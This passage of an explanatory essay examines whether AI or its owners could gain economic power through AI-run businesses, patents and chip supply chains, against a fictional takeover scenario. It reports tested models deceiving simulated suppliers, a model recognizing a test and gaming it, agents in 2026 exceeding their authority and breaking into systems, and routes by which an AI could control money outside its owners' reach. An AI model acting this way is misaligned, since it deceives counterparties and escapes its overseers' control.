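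The scores also depend on conduct that would be risky in a real business. All three models that Andon Labs tested in late September deceived their simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers could sue, and the people behind the business would have to answer them.

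Some models may also recognize the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the research paper, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Knowing how the simulation works could help another model, so recognition might raise or lower scores. A final balance doesn't show which effect occurred. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending test, says more generally that such totals explain little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

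### Real businesses in 2026

Andon Labs went from office fridges to a retail shop in April 2026, when it put an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. They said they had no plans for a chain and wanted to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have.

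Luna decided what kind of shop to run, chose the stock, interviewed staff and set their shifts. It also found decorators online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. But Luna struggled with permits, and Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson acknowledged that people had helped, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs legally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

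Luna estimates that the shop needs to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about half of that. The shop was down about $13,000 in its first weeks, and by September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, five months of it would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 that had gone. But sales also lagged far behind the cost of running the AI, according to a visiting reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

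Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults a human "Board" when it gets stuck. The visiting reporter thought people still had to approve everything. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

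Luna also has memory problems. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance rules it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has similar problems. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini, hires human baristas and orders supplies. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. A barista complained that Mona regularly asked him to buy things with his own money. He was happy with his salary, and Andon Labs said in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* that it would have stepped in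 if Mona had offered too little.

Shops have rent and staff to pay, so an AI might do better with a business that exists only online. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AIs think up their own companies and compete for real customers. Eight of the businesses on its page, including one that sells funeral programmes and another called Santa Picked Up, had little trouble setting up websites, but they made only 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142.

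Andon Labs nevertheless expects other people to want AI managers. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking so that they can run a customer's company without owning it. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list.

### How an AI could hold property

Luna described the arrangement differently in an interview with Sherwood News, claiming "I own and operate Andon Market." Luna cannot legally own the shop, because only a legal person can own property, sign a contract or sue. A legal person is a human being or an organization that the law treats as a person, such as a company. AI systems do not have that status, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule it out.

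An AI could rely on a nominee, a person who holds property in their own name for somebody else's benefit. Unlike a human client, the AI would have no right to sue a nominee who took the money, so it would need another way to keep the nominee loyal, such as regular payments or the prospect of more money later.

A cryptocurrency wallet gives software more direct control over money. Whoever has the secret key can spend the coins, and the network doesn't check whether that is a person, so software with a key can pay for things without a bank account or a nominee. But whoever runs the computer may be able to copy the key or switch the software off. Many sellers don't accept cryptocurrency, and exchanges that turn it into ordinary money usually ask for identification. A court could also decide that the coins belong to the software's owner.

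Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way around the problem in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company, or LLC, is a common American form of business that can own property and make contracts. Its owners, called members, write an agreement about how to run it. Bayern argued that a person could set up an LLC, write an agreement that commits the company to follow software's decisions, and then leave. The company would have no human members, but it would still be a legal person.

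However, under the model law behind many states' rules, an LLC normally closes after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, rejected that reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that legislatures had not intended LLC laws to give software the powers of a person and that courts should not interpret them that way. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued that software could control companies. He warned that criminals would find this useful and that states competing for incorporation business would be slow to prevent it.

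Even if Bayern is right about the statute, the company would still need a bank, and banks generally ask for the name of a human who controls the account. An AI may not need Bayern's company, because it can direct a firm's property without owning any if the firm's human owners approve whatever it recommends. That power lasts only as long as the owners keep agreeing, and the profits legally belong to them.

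AI agents acted outside their authority in several incidents in 2026, and some broke into other organizations' computer systems. In the best-known accounts, the agents gained access and information but kept no money or property.

### The first step of a takeover by commerce

Today's AI systems can run a small business for months, but not yet reliably at a profit, and the businesses depend on people for their legal existence. Profitability is likely to improve before legal independence does. Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, with newer models, better tools and a few strict procedures, none of which required a breakthrough.

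But an AI would need more than better shopkeeping for the kind of takeover Tegmark describes. His team could reinvest every dollar at once because a website supplied both the work and the customers. Andon Labs' online businesses show how hard it can be to find customers when none are supplied. If an AI did find them, the money would go first to the business's owners, who could use it to buy more shops and put the same AI in charge of them all.

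## Patents and the DABUS rulings

Running shops would be a slow way for an AI to take over the world. In Tegmark's story, the Omega Team gets far more of its economic power from inventions, which it patents through proxies. If one AI did invent most new things, and one owner held all the patents on them, everybody else might need that owner's permission to make a new battery or cancer drug.

### What a patent gives its owner

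A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of the application. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious to people who work in the field, and the applicant must publish a description that would let a skilled reader reproduce it. Once the patent expires, anyone may copy the invention, which can cost the owner a lot of money. *AI Meets The Lab* (2026), a briefing on drug research by the law firm Jones Day, estimates that expiring patents will put more than $200 billion in branded drug revenue at risk by the end of the decade.

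A patent applies only in the territory it was granted for. A company that patents a battery only in the United States can keep copies out of American shops, but it can't stop a factory in Vietnam from making the battery for Vietnamese drivers. For that it would need a Vietnamese patent, and it would have to seek protection in every other market it cared about. Patent offices don't look for infringers, so the owner has to find them, sue them and persuade a judge to make them stop or pay. Because patents depend on governments for enforcement, an AI at odds with governments could not use patents against them.

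### The DABUS rulings

Stephen Thaler, a physicist and computer scientist, spent years trying to get patent offices to accept an AI as an inventor. He claimed that his system, DABUS, had come up with a flashing light for search and rescue and a food container with a fractal surface, and that he had contributed nothing to either idea. He applied for patents in Britain in 2018 and in the United States in 2019, naming DABUS as the only inventor.

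Thaler wanted the patents for himself, however, and his American applications included a document that transferred all of DABUS's rights to him. A patent's inventor and owner are often different, since employers commonly own what their employees invent. Even if Thaler had won, a human would have owned the patents.

Thaler lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Supreme Court had already held that this word ordinarily means a human being. The judges also noted that the Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe the invention is theirs. Thaler had sworn this on DABUS's behalf. He pointed out that the Act lets "whoever" invents something patent it, and that "whoever" can include companies. The court replied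 that the applicant must still satisfy the definition of an inventor, and that its own earlier decisions had held that companies and governments cannot be inventors. Thaler also claimed that patents for AI inventions would encourage innovation, but the court dismissed this as speculative and without any basis in the Act.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Thaler also argued that he was entitled to DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The judges held that this principle applies to physical property, and an invention isn't physical. Under British law, the right to a patent starts with a human inventor, and anyone else has to get it through that person. If a machine did all the inventing, there is no such person, so the machine's owner has no right to a patent.

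Neither court decided whether DABUS had invented anything, because neither patent office had challenged Thaler's account. The American judges also left open whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI's help.

Most other countries that considered the applications refused them. South Africa granted a patent without substantive examination, according to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*. Nobody had checked whether the invention was new, so the grant is weak evidence of how a South African court would rule. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a compromise that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention, a description he disputes. In June 2025 a Swiss court indicated that a person could qualify as the inventor by supplying training data, shaping the AI's processing and recognizing that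 the result was patentable.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's patent case in 2023. Mondaq's *The Final Word?* reports that in March 2026 the court also declined to hear his case for registering copyright in a picture made by his AI.

### Who owns what an AI helps to invent

These rulings do little to stop a company from collecting patents on things its AI helped to invent. The USPTO (2025) told American patent examiners in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* to treat AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when the systems generate ideas. A person who uses one is the inventor if they conceived the invention, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", not just a goal or a research plan.

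In its earlier guidance, from February 2024, the office borrowed a test that courts use to identify joint inventors and applied it to determine whether the human had contributed enough. The new version drops that test for someone working alone with an AI, on the grounds that an AI cannot be a joint inventor. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration, since the case law was the same, and they report that the office is encouraging examiners to be more willing to grant patents. The guidance was still in force a year later, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026).

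It leaves unclear whether people who ask an AI for a solution and simply accept it count as inventors. Mondaq's *When AI Generates The Idea* describes a hypothetical engineer who asks an AI how to charge a battery more efficiently without producing more heat. The AI proposes a new design and suggests wording for the patent. The engineer recognizes the design's value and tells a team to build it. The article concludes that the engineer may still count as the inventor, but Crowell & Moring advise businesses not to assume so.

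If a colleague had given the engineer the same finished design, the colleague would be the inventor. Because an AI can't be an inventor, a court would have to decide whether the engineer conceived the design by coming to understand it, or whether the design has no inventor and can't be patented.

The engineer would probably get the patent anyway, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. But the patent could be at risk later if a rival facing a lawsuit asked to see what the engineer had typed. A careful company would have its staff work on each design and keep notes before applying. This would be much harder for someone hoping to patent millions of designs that no person had read than for a company with a thousand engineers.

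Patents are a poor way for an AI acting for itself to gain power. It can't be the inventor, and it can't own a patent because it isn't a legal person. The people and companies that own or use AI can own patents.

### How patents could still concentrate power

No company is close to owning the field now. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports on the latest annual count by the data firm IFI CLAIMS. For generative AI, which produces text and images, the World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 inventions in patent filings from 2014 to 2023, more than 38,000 of them from China. The largest holder, Tencent, had about 2,000, or less than 4 per cent. These figures cover patents on AI itself, and nobody has a good count of inventions that AI helped to make, because applicants generally don't have to declare that they used it.

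The owner of a far better AI could try to block its competitors with patents. In the early 1780s James Watt wanted his steam engine to turn a wheel, but James Pickard held a patent covering the obvious method, a crank, so Watt's firm used a system of gears instead. An AI could search for the crank, the gears and every other workable arrangement, and its owner could patent them all before anyone else needed one. Lawyers call a patent that stands in the way of another product a blocking patent. It can even block an improvement that someone else has patented.

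Even weak patents could deter competitors if one owner held enough of them. Suppose an owner sues a small company over 50 patents, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving in court. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Fighting even one American patent case through trial can cost millions of dollars, so the small company might pay for a licence or leave the market without challenging any of the patents in court.

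The owner could also keep its best inventions secret. A trade secret doesn't need a human inventor, requires no publication and never expires, so it suits work that an AI has done alone. But competitors may use the same idea if they discover it themselves or work it out by taking a product apart. Secrecy therefore works better for a manufacturing process that stays inside the factory than for a gadget sold to the public. A powerful owner would probably patent whatever customers can inspect and keep the rest secret.

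### What could stop a patent flood

Requiring a human inventor provides some protection. According to National Law Review's *Preexamination III*, AI tools can now easily produce text in the form of patent claims and find gaps between existing patents, but something can look like an invention without anyone having conceived it.

Obviousness may be a bigger obstacle. Examiners ask whether an invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If everyone in the field has a capable AI, a person with ordinary skill can find many things that once required exceptional ability. Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who argued Thaler's American appeal, has suggested that sufficiently advanced machines could eventually make everything obvious under this test.

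This protection has two weaknesses. The Federal Circuit noted in Thaler's case that, under American law, an invention found through routine testing can still count as non-obvious. An examiner therefore can't reject an invention merely because an AI found it easily. The obviousness test also compares the invention with what ordinary practitioners can do, so if one company's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, its ideas may not be obvious to anybody outside the company. The protection is weakest when a single AI has a large lead, which is the case that worries the pessimists.

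Competitors can also publish first. An invention isn't new if prior art, meaning earlier public material, already describes it in enough detail for others to make it. IBM ran a technical bulletin for 40 years partly to stop others from patenting ideas it had decided not to patent. With AI, a university or a group of smaller companies could do this on a much larger scale. They would need a model good enough to find the ideas in time, which would be easier to get if open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones.

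Governments can override patents they have granted. Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, allows a country to issue a compulsory licence, which lets somebody else use an invention without the owner's consent. Would-be users must normally try to negotiate first, though governments can waive this in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence can't be exclusive, use under it must be mainly to supply the home market, and the owner must receive adequate payment. A country can also order a licence for a patent that blocks a later invention, if the later invention is an important technical advance of considerable economic significance and can't be used without infringing the earlier patent. The earlier patent's owner is entitled to a licence for the later invention in return.

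Brazil issued a compulsory licence in 2007 for efavirenz, an HIV drug, after failing to agree a price with the patent's owner, Merck. It set a royalty of 1.5 per cent and imported cheaper copies from India. US law lets the federal government and its contractors use any patented invention. The patent's owner can sue for compensation but can't make them stop. In 1917, when patent disputes were delaying the production of military aircraft, the US government pressed manufacturers to pool their patents.

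As a last resort, a country can abolish patents. The Netherlands did so in 1869 and went without them until 1912. Repeal would be harder today because World Trade Organization members have promised to grant patents, but a government that feared losing control of its economy might accept a trade dispute.

All these measures require a government willing to act against the owner. In Tegmark's story the government would not do so, because the Omega Team chooses the candidates. A compulsory licence also lets a competitor use an invention without necessarily supplying the know-how to make it, so an owner who kept the important details secret could still be hard to replace.

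### How much of an invention's value its owner keeps

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value they created between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), NBER's summary of his paper. At that average rate, an invention worth $100 billion to society would earn its innovator $2.2 billion in extra profit, and other people would get the other $97.8 billion, largely through lower prices.

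Nordhaus counted as innovators' gains only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. The more of the value of higher productivity innovators keep, the more their profits rise and the less prices fall. Using data on American non-farm business, he estimated that innovators captured 7 per cent of the benefit in the first year, and that this share then shrank by 20 per cent a year as patents expired, competitors copied the invention and better products appeared.

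A simplified calculation shows how a 7 per cent share in the first year becomes 2.2 per cent overall. If an invention brings the same benefit every year indefinitely, and future benefits are discounted at 9 per cent a year, the innovator keeps *a* × 0.09 / (0.09 + *d*) of the total discounted benefit, where *a* is the share captured in the first year and *d* is the annual rate at which that share shrinks. With Nordhaus's figures, that is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2 per cent. The other rows below use hypothetical figures.

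| Share captured in first year | Yearly loss of that share | Kept from a $100 billion invention |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | $2.2 billion |
| 7% | 5% | $4.5 billion |
| 50% | 20% | $15.5 billion |
| 50% | 5% | $32 billion |
| 90% | 0% | $90 billion |

Nordhaus applied his estimate to the dot-com boom. Between 1995 and 2000, investors had added about $6 trillion to the value of technology companies, which would have been justified if those companies could keep 90 per cent of the value of their innovations. By his estimate, they could capture only about $400 billion. His revised paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value of their innovations.

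The figure is an average, and companies with strong patents on well-defined products, such as drug makers, can keep much more. It also comes from an economy in which many firms could imitate one another. The owner of an unrivalled AI could capture more in the first year by charging each customer close to the most that customer would pay. It could also keep its profits for longer. Today, profits often move to a different company when a better product replaces an old one, but they would stay with the AI's owner if the AI invented every replacement. Strong competition between AI developers would have the opposite effect, since a rival's AI could soon find a way around almost any invention.

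Even a small share could make one owner very rich if it applied to everything. If a single company made inventions worth $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world now produces in a year, it would keep $2.2 trillion at Nordhaus's rate, and everyone else would gain the other $97.8 trillion. People who lost their wages to the same inventions might still be worse off.

### Developers and their customers' discoveries

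In 2026 AI developers began to talk openly about keeping a larger share of the value their technology helps create. In January OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, the company could use licensing and intellectual property agreements to "share in the value created". The Information reported that at Davos she gave the example of OpenAI taking a licence to a drug that a customer had discovered with its technology.

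Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of whatever its users discovered. Kevin Weil, a senior figure at the company, denied it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he says that Friar meant possible deals with large organizations, that OpenAI was not making any at the time, and that individual users would not be affected. In February, Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might pay a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, but also said it had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). In April, OpenAI announced a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* connected the partnership with Friar's idea, but neither company responded to its questions.

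OpenAI would need royalties on many successful drugs to add much to its revenue. If it received 5 per cent of the sales of a drug that sold $2 billion a year, it would earn $100 million a year. It would need 200 such drugs to match the $20 billion in annualized revenue that Friar reported for 2025. A developer that demanded too much would also lose customers to a rival that charged only for computing, if the rival's model was nearly as good.

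A developer can control its users' discoveries through contracts, without relying on patent law. For example, the terms of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold Server, a free tool for predicting protein structures, forbid commercial use and any use of the results that gives a company rights in them. Foley Hoag's *The AI Tools Speeding Up Drug Discovery Come With Risky Fine Print* (2026) warns that a university laboratory could break these terms merely by using the server in research funded by a biotech company. A machine's owner can set such conditions on its use, even though Thaler could not get rights to an invention by owning the machine behind it.

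Developers can avoid the argument over royalties by doing the research themselves. Anthropic announced on 27 October 2026 that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-employee company developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026). If a drug succeeds, Anthropic can patent it and sell it like any other drug company, with a person named as the inventor.

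## Chips, data centres and the Cursor cut-off

Anthropic relies on other companies' computers to look for drugs with Claude. It owns very few computers and rents the rest, mainly from Amazon and Google. Those companies need chips they can't make themselves, and chip factories need machines that almost nobody can build. At several points in this chain, only one, two or three companies can do the work. A supplier that nobody can replace can refuse to sell or charge very high prices. To dominate the economy through physical resources, an AI or its owner would have to control these suppliers or find a way around them.

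### From lithography machines to electricity

The chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest features on advanced chips, and they cost roughly $200 million or more each. ASML needs an export licence from the Dutch government, which has never let it ship one of these machines to China. The United States also has a say in exports because the light source comes from California. Machines that ASML has already delivered would keep working for a while after a refusal, but they need its spare parts and engineers.

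TSMC, in Taiwan, uses the machines to make chips that other companies design. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75 per cent of the market for contract manufacturing, against 6 per cent for Samsung and 5 per cent for China's SMIC. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, defines the market more broadly and expected TSMC's share to be only 44 per cent for the year. All three figures include simple chips for cars and household appliances, so they probably understate how much AI developers depend on TSMC.

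TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and kept 58.7 per cent of it as operating profit (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). It has also committed $265 billion to factories in the United States (Lahiri, *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*). Those factories would make American customers less dependent on Taiwan, but no less dependent on TSMC.

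Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, though its exact share is uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of chip clusters, but the database covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Nvidia depends on four or five customers for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon now design their own chips, which saves them from paying Nvidia, but TSMC makes those chips as well as Nvidia's.

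The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. It tightened the rules in 2025, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. The restrictions reduced Nvidia's sales and gave Huawei a protected market.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts the second-quarter revenue shares, which are rounded, at 50 per cent for South Korea's SK hynix, 33 per cent for Samsung and 18 per cent for the American company Micron. Samsung may have taken the lead in the third quarter. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimates HBM revenue for that quarter at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, though Bernstein derived these figures from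 regional export statistics. China's CXMT has 9 per cent of the wider market for working memory (DRAM), according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

A buyer may be unable to get memory even if no supplier refuses to deal with it. SK hynix has promised at least half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 to 14 large customers, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*. Later buyers will have to compete for the rest.

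Electricity has far more suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. A grid operator or local council can block a data centre, but the developer can look for another site or install gas turbines. Power is also cheap compared with chips. At a hypothetical 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, running 1.9 gigawatts for a year would cost about $1 billion, whereas OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025.

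No company controls the whole chip supply chain, and a company that refuses to supply a customer loses sales. TSMC couldn't replace ASML, but ASML would have little use for its machines if TSMC stopped buying them. Governments don't bear those losses directly, which may be why most of the important refusals in the chip trade have come from them.

### Who owns the computing capacity

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures compute by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total, most of it from chips Google designed itself. The table's figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from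 longform.social, which reposts a Network World article about the same data.

| Company | Compute owned, in H100 equivalents | Compute used by its AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 1.6 million |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | no estimate |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 1.0 million |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | no estimate |
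| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | no estimate |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | most of what it uses | 0.6 million |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 million |

These are estimates based on company accounts and analysts' reports, and the ranges are wide. Google's lab, for example, could have used anything from 1 million to 2.5 million. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that outside investors partly own some of the data centres.

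The companies with the best models therefore depend on data-centre owners, some of which sell competing models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2 from Elon Musk's xAI for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

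The five leading labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that may not last. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, which gives them about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's compute did too, and investment would have to more than double every year. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output, and seven doublings would take it past the size of today's world economy. This expansion has to slow down unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

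### Chips and national power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that "the possession of advanced AI chips may define a nation's power". Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang went on to lead AI development at Meta. They argue that a country's influence used to depend on its wealth and population, but that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can buy labour by buying chips. Its economic strength would then depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

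This is the same substitution that makes the human term negligible in Growiec and Prettner's model, and it too requires that no essential work still needs people. As long as electrical work does, for example, a country can't make up for a shortage of electricians with more chips.

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare chips with uranium, which gave power to the states that secured it. Unlike uranium, however, a stock of chips quickly falls behind. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If a country with 5 per cent of it could get no more chips while everyone else's stock kept tripling each year, its share would fall to 1.7 per cent after one year and 0.6 per cent after two. Control of new production therefore matters more than the size of the present stock, so Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have more influence than their own data centres would give them.

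The three authors also doubt that any country could safely use its chips to dominate the rest. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to damage. If a project threatened to give one state control, they expect rivals would sabotage it with cyberattacks or even military strikes, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Their argument is about states, but it applies just as well to a company or an AI that relied on a few big sites.

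### AI revenue and world output

So far, the companies that sell models take in much less revenue than the companies that supply the parts. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together, these equal about 0.11 per cent of world output, which is about $120 trillion a year. The two companies' contribution to output is smaller than that, because economists subtract what a company pays its suppliers, and both spend heavily on compute.

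Both figures come from unnamed sources, not audited accounts, and both project a year's revenue from a shorter period. OpenAI's figure is less reliable because a report in mid-August put it at just over $40 billion, so either it grew by nearly 75% in about six weeks or the two reports measured different things. Anthropic's figure fits better with earlier estimates from Epoch AI, which show it rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approaching $45 billion by May. Growth had slowed by July, as it had to, since seven more quarters at the first quarter's growth rate would take Anthropic's revenue past the output of the entire world.

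DRAM makers, by comparison, took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter alone, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn in a year at the reported rates. Much of this memory goes into phones and ordinary computers, but orders from American cloud companies were driving up the price. Long-term contracts cap the price of about half of what customers buy.

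### The Cursor cut-off

Thousands of companies also depend on AI developers because they build products on models they don't own. Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write software, lets its users choose among models from several developers. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX exercised the option in June and completed the purchase on 14 August.

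Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, with 12 November as the proposed last day and no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites a clause that let it cancel the contract after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. It complained that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI and SpaceX also sell competing models, so the cut-off might have helped OpenAI commercially whatever its reasons were.

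Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", but said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that customers could have kept using the models by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, noted that this would not have restored several convenient features that run through Cursor itself. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

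OpenAI let the cut-off deadline pass without acting, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer the GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. Constantin (2026) confirms the reversal in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the price, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also got more money.

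Anthropic gave another coding tool, Windsurf, far less time. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, a different company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access. In both cases, a supplier objected to its customer's new or prospective owner, but the customer eventually got its supply back.

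Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days in 2026. When a supplier suspends a model, its customers can only wait or use something else. In the earlier cases, OpenAI and Anthropic had each singled out one company, which could negotiate or find a more acceptable owner.

### How much a supplier can charge

A supplier that can credibly threaten to leave can raise its price instead. Suppose the leading model is worth $65 a month to a programmer, and a rival model priced at $20 a month is worth $50. Switching would take $60 worth of work to rewrite instructions and test the results, or $5 a month if the programmer expects to use the rival for a year. The programmer would gain 50 − 20 − 5 = $25 a month by switching and 65 − *p* by staying, where *p* is the leading model's monthly price. The programmer stays as long as 65 − *p* is at least $25, so the leader can charge up to $40.

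The most the leader can charge is the rival's price plus the extra value of the leader's model plus the cost of switching, or $20 + $15 + $5 = $40 a month. At that price the customer still gains $25 a month, but that gain depends entirely on the alternative. If the leader makes its model worth $10 more, it can charge $10 more and the customer is no better off. If the rival's model becomes worth $10 more at the same price, the most the leader can charge falls to $30 and the customer gains the $10.

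Most suppliers charge less than the limit, because a single price of $40 would drive away customers who could switch more easily. New customers have nothing to switch from, so the leader can charge them no more than $35. It might offer them a low price at first and raise it once they have built their work around the model.

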